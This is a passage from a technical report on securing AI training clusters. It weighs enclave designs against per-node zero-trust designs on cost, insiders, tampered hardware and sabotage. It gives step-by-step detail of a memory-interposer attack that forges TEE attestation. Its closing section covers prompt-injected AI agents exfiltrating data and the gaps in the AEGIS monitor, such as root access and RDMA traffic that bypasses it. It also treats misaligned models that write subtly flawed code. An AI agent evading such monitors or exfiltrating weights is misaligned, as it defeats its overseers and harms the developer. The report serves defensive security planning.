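NVIDIA advertises confidential computing at up to 98 per cent of normal performance. Its measurements for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s show throughput losses between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent. The 98 per cent figure is therefore close to the best case, and it applies only to inference.

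The independent B200 test results are broadly consistent with NVIDIA's for inference. A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its performance, while standard software without the right adjustments lost 30 to 40 per cent. But inference can overlap much of its communication with other work, while training exchanges data heavily in every step, so the 98 per cent figure is a poor basis for a training budget.

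NVIDIA promises "full 8-GPU performance" for Hopper with its multi-GPU protection. This may only mean that users can now run all eight GPUs together. If it means protection doesn't slow training, the 22 per cent longer steps on the H200s contradict it.

NVIDIA claims "near-unencrypted performance" across a whole rack of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but gives no figure. According to Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture*, partners' systems were not expected until the second half of 2026, which may explain why no independent test seems to be public yet. The claim also covers only traffic inside each rack.

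The lowest claimed overhead is for filtering on DPUs. Akamai, a security company, advertises "zero performance overhead" for its network rules on NVIDIA's BlueField cards and says the cards enforce them without adding latency, but it gives no measurements. The claim is plausible for the host, because the card does the filtering and the host's processor and GPUs don't have to. It is less certain for the network, because a 400-gigabit port carrying 4,096-byte packets handles about 12 million of them a second, and the card has to match each one against its rules. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* also says, without a test, that the security features of the newer BlueField-4 work "without compromising performance".

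### Which controls a developer can afford

The largest of these tests used eight GPUs, and the example cluster has 8,192. Some sources of delay may shrink at that scale, since bigger models do more computing per exchange. Others would grow, including the number of rounds needed to average the gradients and the chance that one node holds up the rest.

| Control | When the cluster pays | Likely cost | Evidence |
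|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation before a job | At each start | 0.2% per minute of delay, at three starts a day | No published timing |
| Limits on which checkpoint files a node can read | When loading or saving | Probably very small | None, but storage is nearly idle between checkpoints |
| Network partitions | On each packet | Probably very small, because InfiniBand packets already carry a partition label | None |
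| Peer rules on DPUs | On each packet | Unknown | Vendors' claims |
| Encryption on the network card | On each packet | About 0.16%, if the card keeps up with the link | Small laboratory systems |
| TEEs within a server | In each step | 11% to 27% for training all the weights with 16-bit arithmetic or the vendor's standard recipes | Independent tests on eight GPUs |
| TEEs across servers, through bounce buffers | In each step | 80% or more | Calculation only |

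The controls that slow training only a little include the limit on checkpoint files, which reduces the blast radius more than any other control. Slower training is therefore a poor reason to leave them out.

TEEs are harder to justify on a cluster that the developer owns. Steps that are 13 per cent longer would add about 12 days to a 90-day run, and steps that are 27 per cent longer would add 24. At the rental prices used earlier for the example cluster, the extra days would cost roughly $7 million to $19 million, not counting the slower traffic between servers. A developer renting someone else's machines may still decide to pay for TEEs.

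## What does each design cost to operate?

Besides any slowdown in training, each design takes up staff time and sometimes stops the cluster. Per-node zero trust can stop it by rejecting a healthy node, because a synchronous job halts when any node drops out. If one check in 100,000 went wrong, the example cluster would lose about 0.5 per cent of a 60-day run to hourly checks, much less than it already loses to hardware faults. A single error that rejected every node at once could waste more time. A strict enclave rarely stops the cluster, but it delays the staff who work on it, which may be more expensive.

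### When a check rejects a healthy node

*MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large clusters, notes that one failed component can halt a synchronous training job and leave the other processors idle. If the verifier expels a node by mistake, the effect is the same.

Suppose the operator attests every node in the example cluster once an hour for 60 days. That makes

1,024 × 24 × 60 = 1,474,560 checks.

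If one check in 100,000 wrongly rejects a node, the job stops about 15 times. At one in a million, it stops once or twice. If each stop lasts half an hour, 15 stops take 7.5 hours, or 0.5 per cent of the run. Both error rates are assumptions, since no one seems to have published a false-rejection rate for attestation on a training cluster.

The half hour per stop is also uncertain. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that restarting a job of that size at Meta takes up to 10 minutes. On Lablup's much smaller cluster, the median downtime after a failure was 1.9 hours when software retried the job automatically and 3.3 hours when staff restarted it by hand. Fifteen stops would take up to 2.5 hours at Meta's speed and about 50 hours, or 3.4 per cent of the run, at Lablup's manual speed.

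An operator can reduce false stops by repeating a failed check before acting on it. At an error rate of one in 100,000, two false failures in a row would happen once in 10 billion checks if the errors are independent. Repeating the check does not help if the cause persists, as with an outdated entry in the list of approved software.

The operator can also check nodes only when a job starts. Three starts a day make about 184,000 checks in 60 days and, at the higher rate, about two false rejections. A spare can replace a rejected node before training begins. Hourly checks add little security unless they measure programs as they run.

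Another remedy, from Salpekar and colleagues, is to treat each copy of the model as a separate unit, so that when a server fails, only its copy restarts and the others continue. On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3. In the example cluster, a false rejection would take 32 nodes out of training while the other 992 continued, and 15 stalls of 3 minutes would total 45 minutes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also reports simulations in which dividing a run among several loosely connected groups kept more of the cluster working when chips failed.

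This method creates a security risk. Recovering GPUs in Meta's system rejoin quickly by fetching their checkpoint from other GPUs, so healthy nodes have to let others read their weights. The operator can limit the risk by letting a node read only from nodes that hold the same piece of the weights in other copies of the model. This access gives an intruder nothing beyond the piece the node already had.

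### How often large runs stop anyway

Hardware faults are a baseline for judging these numbers. The table scales three published fault counts to 1,024 nodes and 60 days, assuming that faults rise in proportion to the number of machines.

| Cause of the stop | Published count or assumed rate | Stops in the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in Meta's Llama 3 run, 16,384 GPUs | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | About 230 |
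| Faults in a later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | About 140 |
| Faults on Lablup's cluster, 504 GPUs | 17 failures in 55 days | About 300 |
| False rejections | 1 in 10,000 hourly checks | About 150 |
| False rejections | 1 in 100,000 hourly checks | About 15 |
| False rejections | 1 in a million hourly checks | 1 or 2 |

The Llama 3 count comes from Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the 32,000-GPU rate comes from Salpekar and colleagues. Lablup's count is small and includes failures that may not have stopped a job, so its row is the least reliable.

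False rejections would roughly double the number of stops at an error rate of one in 10,000. At one in 100,000, they would add about a tenth to Meta's more recent rate of stops, which its engineers already handle while losing 3 to 5 per cent of training time. ByteDance kept 97 per cent of its time productive over three months on 9,600 GPUs, despite logging more than 44,000 faults, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Frontier developers have already built the tools needed to recover from a false rejection, including spare nodes, frequent checkpoints and automatic restarts.

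Operators also exclude suspect nodes when no security check is involved. Lablup's staff left out nodes that had failed, slowed down or looked unreliable, and three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions. If false rejections also cluster on a few machines, perhaps ones with unusual firmware, the operator can remove those machines and lose little capacity.

### Mistakes that reject every node

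The calculation above treats errors as independent, but the most expensive ones would probably strike many nodes together. Operators can check programs as they run with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of Linux that records hashes of files as the system uses them. Keylime, an open-source attestation tool, sends those records to a verifier, which compares them with a list of approved values. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates made this comparison fail on healthy machines. Ruffin and colleagues also found five ways for an attacker to evade detection.

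If such an update reached all 1,024 nodes before the list was revised, every node would fail its next check. The cluster would stop once but stay down until someone found the cause and corrected the list. A full day's outage would take up 1.7 per cent of the run, over three times as much as the 15 separate stops combined.

An outage of the verifier could do the same. If each node's token lasts an hour, a longer outage leaves every node without a valid identity. The operator can let nodes keep using expired tokens for a while, but an attacker who can take the verifier offline then avoids its checks during that period.

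A sensible precaution is to try each change to the list on a few nodes first. The operator could also have the verifier alert staff instead of expelling nodes when many fail verification together. This would prevent most mass stoppages, but if an intruder compromised many nodes at once, those nodes would stay in the cluster until staff acted, so staff would have to respond quickly.

### Keys and lists to maintain

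Per-node zero trust also creates keys that someone has to issue, replace and protect. Suppose nodes in the example cluster drop out at Meta's recent rate, about 2.4 a day, and a spare replaces each one. If each of the 64 groups described earlier has its own key, every replacement requires new keys for two groups, which have 62 remaining members in total. Software can easily handle the resulting 150 or so deliveries a day, plus another 24,576 for hourly tokens.

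The staff's work is to keep the system dependable. Nodes cannot read their checkpoints after a restart unless the key server is running, and large jobs restart several times a day. Losing a storage key makes the checkpoint it protects unreadable, so the operator needs backup keys, guarded as closely as the originals. Staff also need to rehearse replacing stolen keys, because few clusters can replace keys without stopping. MUNGE's shared key, for example, can be awkward to replace.

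Someone also has to write the list of approved software. Keylime's documentation, in *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, recommends producing it on an air-gapped machine. In their conference talk *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge*, Sturmann and Peters (2025) argued that operators need easier ways to write policies, interpret results and handle updates before remote attestation becomes feasible. A training cluster is easier than most cases because its nodes are nearly identical, so one list may serve all 1,024.

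An enclave uses fewer keys than a cluster that verifies every node. Its operator still needs keys to sign programs, encrypt drives and identify people at the gateway, but can often replace one without touching the nodes.

### What supercomputer operators expect

Tyson Macaulay and Daksha Bhasker, two security specialists, interviewed owners of high-performance computers and other experts about the effort zero trust would take. Their 2024 paper, *High Performance Computing Infrastructure and Zero Trust Architecture*, uses the scale in the *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The model rates each of five areas of security, called pillars, as Traditional, Initial, Advanced or Optimal. At the Traditional level, staff configure accounts and rules largely by hand, and the rules seldom change.

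The table lists the difficulties the study found in each pillar, as summarised by Haddock (2025) in *Challenges and Tradeoffs of Zero Trust Architecture in High Performance Computing*. It also shows how far each applies to a training cluster with one owner.

| Pillar | Difficulty reported | Relevance to a single-owner training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The Optimal level would probably cost too much, add great complexity and make the machine hard to use | Lower, because fewer people log in and one job may fill the cluster |
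| Devices | Automated responses to false alarms could interrupt jobs | Higher, because one interruption can stop the whole run |
| Networks | Encrypting traffic between all processes would need costly staff, skills and licences for key management | Partial, because keys for nodes or groups would be enough |
| Applications and workloads | Continuous assessment would have a huge effect on speed, memory use and usability | Lower, because every node runs the same few programs for weeks |
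| Data | Advanced methods such as TEEs, or computing on data that stays encrypted, would add long delays | Low for limits on checkpoint files, which need neither method |

Macaulay and Bhasker concluded that the Traditional level suits high-performance computing best, according to UBC ARC's *Zero Trust Architecture in HPC and AI Environments* (2025), a notice for a talk on their paper. Traditional is the lowest level and resembles a trusted enclave, so their advice amounts to leaving most existing supercomputers roughly as they are. *XaaS* (2024), a paper on combining supercomputers with cloud services, describes supercomputers as either air-gapped or fairly weakly secured, because their operators generally trust users after a careful admission check.

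Interviews show which problems operators worry about, but they record expectations rather than measured costs. Haddock's summary gives no error rates, prices or staff numbers. Several of the objections also concern the Optimal level, and a design that is too expensive at that level can be affordable at a middle one. The objections also depend on the interviewees' priorities. HPCwire (2023), reporting on a paper about securing these machines, described performance as paramount and said operators will not adopt measures that impede it. A developer worried mainly about model theft might accept a slowdown that a research centre would refuse.

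The paper's review was also less independent than usual. Carleton University's *Pulse & Praxis Journal* (2024) says the journal reviews submissions rigorously, but the journal belongs to a research centre at the university, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Zero Trust in HPC* lists Macaulay as a member of that centre. The findings may still be right, but they would carry more weight if another group had repeated them.

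Some operators have gone further than the study recommends, as Alam and colleagues did with the access system for Isambard-AI. Other centres still regard the hard problems as unsolved. In *Zero Trust in HPC Centers*, a discussion session for supercomputer staff, Indiviglio, Bewtra and Lee (2025) asked how to authorise each request in a parallel job without slowing the job unacceptably, and how to manage identities across thousands of short-lived nodes. A training cluster can avoid the first problem by authorising each node once per job.

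Of the study's findings, the one about false alarms applies best to training clusters, but the calculation above only partly supports it. Automated rejections can disrupt a synchronous run, but at plausible error rates they disrupt it less than the hardware faults that operators already tolerate.

### The enclave's burden on researchers

The draft SL5 standard has the strictest rules for an enclave, including bans on unsigned code and interactive work. These rules leave some staff idle and slow research, and those losses are harder to measure than the downtime of a stopped cluster.

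Under a signed-code rule, a researcher who changes one line has to wait for tests, a review and a signature. Lablup reports that fixing a mismatch between number formats made its training run 13.7 per cent faster, and that removing some unnecessary work gave another 14.5 per cent. If a review delayed the first fix by a week, the cluster would lose about 20 hours of useful work, more than it would lose to 15 false rejections at half an hour each. Urgent fixes could be reviewed sooner, but even a two-day wait would waste almost six hours.

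Without interactive sessions, researchers would have to develop on a separate cluster that holds no valuable weights and send finished programs to the enclave. Testing on the separate cluster would catch many errors, but some appear only at full scale. Lablup found a storage bottleneck on 60 nodes that had not appeared in tests on two to four. To deal with such faults, a developer would need either a large test cluster outside the enclave or a way to diagnose them inside it using only approved tools.

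Outside libraries and data have to pass screening before they enter. Data screening has to be automatic, with people reviewing only samples and items that the software flags. A trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) is about 750 billion words of English, which would take one person about 5,700 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. A small library is easier to inspect, but researchers add and update libraries often, so the screening is continuous work.

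Staff vetting limits who can help. Background checks take time, some good candidates will fail or refuse them, and a supplier's expert cannot simply log in when something breaks. Keeping two vetted engineers on site at all hours takes at least nine people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or illness.

Physical media add more routine work. Under a tight egress cap, a developer who wants to store one checkpoint a day elsewhere has to move 12 TB a day out of the cluster on encrypted drives. Someone has to label each drive, record who handled it, escort it and confirm that the copy is readable. The cluster keeps training meanwhile, so the burden is mostly staff time and the delay before a backup or finished model arrives.

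A rough calculation can compare these costs with the cost of false rejections. At the rental prices used earlier, 7.5 hours of the example cluster cost about $180,000 to $250,000. If enclave rules made 100 researchers 10 per cent less productive for 60 days, and each researcher cost the company $500,000 a year, the lost work would be worth about $820,000. Every number in the second estimate is a guess, and a developer could avoid much of the loss by keeping small experiments outside the enclave. But the enclave's cost would be negligible only if it affected few researchers or slowed them very little.

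There is little evidence from existing enclaves. Haddock, who writes for a security contractor, says the isolated systems that US agencies build for sensitive programmes are very expensive and make it hard to share information the agencies need, but he gives no figures. Anthropic has been measuring how much productivity is lost in its isolated prototypes, and a published result would be more useful than any estimate.

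Under per-node zero trust, an operator who wants to check running programs against an approved list must still approve and sign code in advance, as with an enclave. Otherwise the verifier will reject any node that runs a researcher's new script, even a harmless one. Researchers keep more freedom only if the operator checks just the operating system and firmware, but that would also let an intruder's code through.

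### Patching

Training hardware needs frequent maintenance, including urgent security patches and firmware updates, according to *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running through interruptions. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 47 planned stops in 54 days for such updates and for changes to settings or data.

Both designs have to schedule these stops. One way is to patch spare nodes first and swap them in whenever the job restarts for another reason. With the same proportion of spares as Lablup, the example cluster would have about 50 spares and need 21 restarts to replace all 1,024 nodes, which would take about nine days at Meta's recent fault rate. That is fast enough for routine updates but slow for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Such a flaw would justify stopping the run.

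Per-node verification makes patching more work because a patch changes the software that the verifier measures. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* warns that a machine will fail attestation after a kernel or system update. The operator has to add the new measurements to the approved list, update the nodes and then delete the old measurements. If the operator deletes them too early, the verifier rejects every node still waiting for the patch. Until they are deleted, an intruder can restart a node with the old, flawed software and still pass.

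Signatures can remove some of this work. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) proposes updates that carry a signature for each changed file, so the verifier can recognise a legitimate update without a new list entry. The method worked for 99.76 per cent of the packages in two main repositories of Alpine Linux. It covers the operating system but not firmware, so a GPU returned from repair with newer firmware could still fail its check.

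In an enclave, no verifier rejects the patched node, but the patch must first cross the boundary. The operator downloads it outside, checks its signature, tests it and carries or sends it in. Those checks matter because attackers can tamper with the source. The 2021 paper describes a case in which a compromised mirror, a server that distributes copies of software, supplied a version with a flaw that gave an attacker remote access. Until the patch is installed, every node inside keeps the same known flaw. The delay is tolerable if the boundary holds, but it gives an intruder who is already inside more time to spread.

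### Debugging

Automation handles most faults in a large run. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days of the Llama 3 run. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that collects records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds to find the server that is holding up the job. It identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of about 1,500 failures caused on purpose.

Such a tool works well in an enclave because the analysis can stay inside. The records total less than 1 MB per GPU, or up to about 8 GB for the example cluster, and sending one full set out under a cap of 1 megabit a second would take 18 hours.

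Diagnosing difficult faults requires engineers with access to the cluster's data. Numerical errors interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job 37 times, and engineers traced them to seven machines in investigations lasting several hours to several days. Lablup credits the diagnosis of its storage bottleneck to five organisations sharing one monitoring system, and concludes that no single team could have isolated the cause. An enclave operator would have to vet the suppliers' engineers, bring them on site or release selected measurements, any of which takes longer than giving a supplier a login.

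Under per-node zero trust, outside experts can work with credentials limited to particular nodes and hours, but their tools can trigger the checks. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) simulated an attack on a server by running a script that was not on the approved list. An engineer who runs an unapproved diagnostic script can trigger the same check. The operator can approve a set of diagnostic tools in advance, or take the node out of the job and relax its checks there. Taking it out is safer, but some faults appear only during the full run.

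### Responding to a break-in

Quick isolation is a strong argument for per-node verification. In the 2019 experiment, Keylime detected the unapproved script in under a second. Within about three seconds, the other servers had reset their encrypted connections to the suspect machine and banned it from the network. In an enclave without identities for each node, staff would have to identify the machine, then disconnect it at a switch or through the management plane.

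Automatic isolation also stops a synchronous job, so an intruder could fail a check to halt training. Someone with root on a node gains little from this, because they could already crash the node. The risk is greater if an attacker can make healthy nodes fail the check, for example by corrupting the approved list.

Investigating a breach is hard under either design. HPCwire says preserving a hard drive for forensic study may make sense on a PC but not on a high-performance computer. Purdue University's *High Performance Computing (HPC) Security*, a policy for its research machines, lists complex multi-user workloads and high data throughput among the obstacles to incident response. A cluster with one owner avoids the first obstacle but not the second. Each node in Lablup's cluster has about 3.7 TB of memory, which would take about two and a half minutes to copy over the 200-gigabit storage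 network. A copy of the memory of all 1,024 nodes would take up 3.8 petabytes, more than Lablup's entire storage system can hold.

Investigators therefore need to narrow the search. Records of which peers each node connected to and which files it read let them copy the memory of a few suspect nodes and return the rest to work. An enclave operator can keep similar records without enforcing rules inside, but an intruder who holds a shared key can falsely attribute them to another machine. A separate key for each node makes the records more trustworthy, even if the operator never uses it to refuse a connection.

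## How do the designs fare against insiders, tampered hardware and AI agents?

Rules about which nodes may contact each other work against an intruder who has to spread, but an administrator already has access to many machines, a tampered network card is already installed, and a saboteur may need only one node. Neither design reliably stops these attackers, though each limits some of them. The enclave's locks, guards and egress cap make it harder to open a server or steal the whole model. Per-node zero trust keeps a tampered switch from reading the traffic and can limit what one administrator or AI agent reaches. The best defence against several of these attackers is part of neither design, such as requiring two people to approve sensitive actions.

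### RAND's scale of attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, ranks attackers in five categories of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers opportunistic attempts. OC3 is a mixed group that includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees, while OC4 and OC5 are state operations. Thiergart and colleagues plan for OC5, which they describe as equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

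RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights. With help from experts, its team scored how likely each one would be to succeed in a single operation by each attacker category, OC1 to OC5. Eight of the 38 are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with commonplace security, so they do not measure how well either cluster design would hold up. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but much less about physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks and attackers recruiting staff, though they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

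RAND also reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, but the earlier calculation of the egress cap assumed that the operator would find an intruder within 90 days. If it took two years, the cap for the whole cluster would have to fall to about 250 kilobits a second to protect the example model's 2 TB, or to about 16 kilobits (2 KB) a second to protect the compressed copy.

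### An administrator with valid authority

In an enclave, an administrator who runs the storage system can read every checkpoint, so they can steal the weights without breaking into anything. The egress cap stops them from sending the weights out quickly, but 2 TB fits on a small drive, so the operator depends on searches at the door and rules against working alone.

Checking the identity of nodes does not stop an administrator from misusing their access, because the request comes from an approved machine, with a valid credential, for a task that administrators normally perform. An administrator who controls the verifier could even approve their own software to obtain the checkpoint keys.

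Per-node zero trust gives the operator more places to divide authority. One team can approve software while another runs the key server, so that no one person can read the weights. Isambard-AI's builders follow the same principle by giving no administrator power over all services. An enclave's operator can also divide roles, but an enclave has fewer internal checks, so someone who holds only one role would be stopped at fewer points.

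If each of the example cluster's 20 administrators has a 1 per cent chance of turning against the developer during a run, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent. If every sensitive action needs two administrators, at least two must turn, and the chance of that is 1.7 per cent. Cutting the number of administrators to five would reduce the 18 per cent to about 5 per cent without a new approval rule. These figures assume that administrators turn independently and that the second person examines each request. But a state could recruit a pair on purpose, and RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job.

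Thiergart and colleagues would require two people for critical operations on protected models and for access to the rooms that hold them. They also propose five levels of staff vetting, the top two of which include interviews with the person and their references. They are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop an OC5 operation without a government's help. That doubt applies equally to both designs, since both have to trust some people.

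Some insiders can steal ideas without touching a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to training methods and other know-how. The people consulted for the report rated human routes, such as recruiting staff, as highly feasible for attackers at every level from OC1 to OC5. An engineer can also give a method away by accident in a conversation or a conference talk. The losses could be large because, according to the report, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief two years behind who stole the latest methods would need only an eighth as much computing as before.

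Neither cluster design controls what people remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge so that fewer people understand a whole method, with stricter divisions at higher levels of security. This is difficult on a training cluster, where an engineer tracing a fault may need to read the entire program.

### Tampered cards, switches and firmware

A supplier, or someone along the delivery route, can alter equipment before it reaches the cluster. The operator then installs it inside the boundary.

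In an enclave, a tampered switch can read and change unencrypted traffic. It can also ignore partition keys, because the fabric enforces them. Encryption between the network cards prevents most of this, though the switch can still drop packets and stall the run. Per-node zero trust therefore has a clear advantage against tampered switches, and it adds little overhead if the cards can encrypt at full speed.

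A tampered network card is more dangerous because the card encrypts the data, so it handles the data unencrypted and holds the keys. If the card is a DPU, it also enforces the rules about which peers the node may contact. The operator therefore has to trust the card's manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that decrypt data only inside the chip and encrypt it again before it leaves, which would keep both the host and the card from reading it. They find that current commercial chips fall short of their requirements and advise developers to approach manufacturers early, since such features take years to develop.

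Attestation cannot catch a firmware change that the manufacturer built and signed, because the approved measurement then matches the tampered version. It may also miss an extra chip soldered to a circuit board, because such a chip need not report any measurement.

Physical inspection covers some of these cases. Suppose the example cluster has one network card for each of its 8,192 GPUs, and the operator takes apart a random 5 per cent of the cards. If 16 cards carry an implant, the chance of finding at least one is about 56 per cent. If only one does, the chance is 5 per cent. Sampling therefore works better against a bad batch than against a careful attacker. Limits on each node reduce what a careful attacker can steal, because a single implant can then collect only that node's thirty-second of the weights, not the whole checkpoint store.

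An implant might also have its own radio, which would bypass the egress cap because the cap applies only to the operator's links. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. At 10 megabits a second, a hidden radio could send the compressed copy of the example model in about 28 hours. Thiergart and colleagues would put the racks that handle protected models in shielded enclosures, inside rooms that block radio signals. Verifying nodes cannot replace this shielding.

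The same draft calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on each connection between sites, so that a flaw or backdoor in one does not expose the traffic. Doing this on every port of a GPU fabric would put another 16,384 devices in the path of the training traffic, which few developers would accept.

### Physical access to memory and cables

Someone who can open a server can attack the TEE itself. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe an attack on current server processors from Intel and AMD that they first published in October 2025. On an Intel machine it works as follows:

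1. The attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot, and records the traffic that crosses it. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000.
2. The attacker, who also controls the operating system, moves the data used by Intel's signing program onto the memory module under observation. They then clear the processor's cache repeatedly, so that the program has to fetch the data from memory where the interposer can see it.
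3. The processor's memory encryption is deterministic, which means that the same value at the same address always produces the same scrambled result. The signing program uses a small table of numbers, and the attacker learns what each entry looks like when encrypted. By watching which entries the program fetches, they recover its secret key a few bits at a time.
4. One signature is enough to reveal the key. The attacker can then sign false attestation reports for software running without any protection.

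The researchers extracted the keys from fully updated machines. They also passed an NVIDIA attestation check by presenting another computer's attestation as their own, and ran GPU work outside a TEE. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and works on the newer DDR5 memory, unlike two similar attacks published a month earlier.

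Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel wrote in its announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide mitigations, for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption on existing processors through an update.

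Other descriptions of these processors overstate their protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says that Intel's TEE detects memory that has been corrupted, moved or replaced with an old copy. But Chuang and colleagues write that the move to server processors removed integrity guarantees and protection against replaying old data, so an operator should not rely on that detection when an attacker can reach the memory slots.

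In the example cluster, an attacker with a stolen key could get an unapproved machine past the verifier and receive the keys to one piece of the model. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure, which a developer who owns all 1,024 nodes can easily do. An attacker could then no longer use a key stolen from a processor elsewhere, and would have to reach a listed machine inside the building. Attestation therefore still works against remote attackers, but only as long as the enclave's guards keep others away from the servers.

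Maintenance gives an insider a chance to fit an interposer. Fitting one to a running server means switching it off, which would stop a synchronous run and attract attention. But a server on the repair bench is already open, and at Meta's recent failure rate, nodes in the example cluster drop out more than twice a day. The operator should inspect the memory slots before a repaired node returns, because attestation may not reveal an interposer.

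Some attacks on attestation need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation, derive their attestation keys. The attack exploits a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware, runs its own code on the chip's security processor, and then bypasses weak controls on the fuses that store the secret. A list of approved processors would not help if the compromised processor was on it.

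Cables are easier to protect than memory. A tap on one fabric cable in the example cluster would collect mainly gradients and intermediate results for one piece of the model. The storage cables carry the weights, in checkpoints of about 12 TB. If each node encrypts its files before sending them, a tap on those cables is useless, and the encryption work comes in short bursts. Thiergart and colleagues also require physically protected cable runs. An enclave's operator could rely on these instead of encrypting the fabric, but would have to trust everyone who can reach the cables.

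### A saboteur who wants to spoil the run

RAND's 2024 scale covers only theft, so its scores cannot be used to tell which attackers could sabotage a training run. Thiergart and colleagues also consider sabotage, and expect rival states to have strong reasons to steal advanced models or stop others from having them.

Some controls that limit theft don't prevent sabotage. Limiting a node to its own piece of the checkpoint keeps a thief from getting the other 31 pieces, but a saboteur can make the whole checkpoint unusable by deleting that one piece. A better protection in either design is storage that blocks requests to overwrite or delete a checkpoint for a fixed period, whatever credentials they carry. Per-node zero trust also creates a new target, the checkpoint keys, so no single administrator should be able to erase both the keys and their backups.

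Quiet corruption is harder to detect than deletion. In August 2026, OSG, a consortium that shares research computing in the US, warned its members about GPUThor (OSG, 2026). In this attack, a program on a GPU reads memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring cells, enough of them to defeat the error correction that had stopped earlier attacks of this kind. On a cluster with one owner, the program would have to arrive inside a library or training code. Startup attestation would not reveal the damage.

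Staff might also mistake sabotage for an accidental numerical error. Meta's engineers took up to several days to trace some of these errors, and a saboteur would choose ones that are harder to find.

The operator can instead have another node repeat a random 1 per cent of each node's calculations and compare the answers. If a saboteur falsifies 300 calculations, the chance of catching at least one is 95 per cent, but it drops to about 10 per cent if they falsify only ten. Checking adds about 1 per cent more computing, plus the work of moving the inputs. GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, so two nodes that are working correctly can get slightly different answers. The comparison therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a patient saboteur can keep their changes within that tolerance.

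Recalculation does not help against poisoned training data, which can get past both designs.

### AI agents that run code in the cluster

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. In a cluster, it acts with the credentials of the person who started it. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) study what happens when someone takes control of an agent by hiding instructions in a data file, a shared folder or the output of a tool. The agent cannot reliably tell these instructions from its user's.

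This agent passes identity checks because its login is still valid. File permissions let it read whatever its user can read, which may include other projects. The firewall has to allow its encrypted connection to the company that runs the language model, and the agent can send data out through that connection. A developer that runs its own model inside an enclave could close the connection, and the egress cap would then apply to anything the agent tried to send.

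Li and colleagues built AEGIS, which checks an AI agent's behaviour as well as its identity. Before the agent starts, the operator fixes a profile of what the task allows, including files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data. A monitor in each node's operating system records what the agent opens, sends and runs. Every second, the monitor sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for agents that pass data to each other through shared files. Its responses range from slowing an agent down to ending its job and cancelling its credentials.

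The team tested AEGIS on one server with four attacks, one for each way they had identified to take over an agent or move data out. They ran each attack three times, and AEGIS detected all 12 runs, usually about half a second after the attack began. By then, the agents had typically sent out 50 to 519 bytes. That is a negligible part of a model, but enough to carry a 256-bit encryption key, which takes up 32 bytes.

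In a separate simulation, the team removed one type of check at a time. AEGIS detected all four attacks with every check in place. Without its list of known attack patterns, its behavioural constraints detected three and missed the attack through a compromised tool. With only a rule on which file paths an agent could use, it detected none. Network filters, file auditing and a strict sandbox each detected two.

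These percentages come from four attacks that the team designed to test its own defence, so one more miss would change a rate by 25 points. The lower figure is the better guide to new attacks, since a list of known patterns cannot recognise an unfamiliar one. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but with so few trials the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7 per cent. If a false alarm suspended a job on a training node, the whole synchronous run would stop.

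AEGIS depends on an uncompromised operating system, so an agent that gains root could defeat it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a profile that allows too much will let harmful actions through. Training clusters have a further gap, which they do not discuss. AEGIS monitors calls to the operating system, which RDMA traffic largely bypasses, so an agent running code on a training node could probably send data to a peer undetected.

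An agent may also cause harm without an outside attacker. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat. Their draft keeps experiments run by AI models away from the weights, but it does not yet include measures specifically for misaligned models. Behavioural limits such as those in AEGIS apply whatever the agent's motive, but they do not stop an agent from writing subtly flawed code within its permissions.

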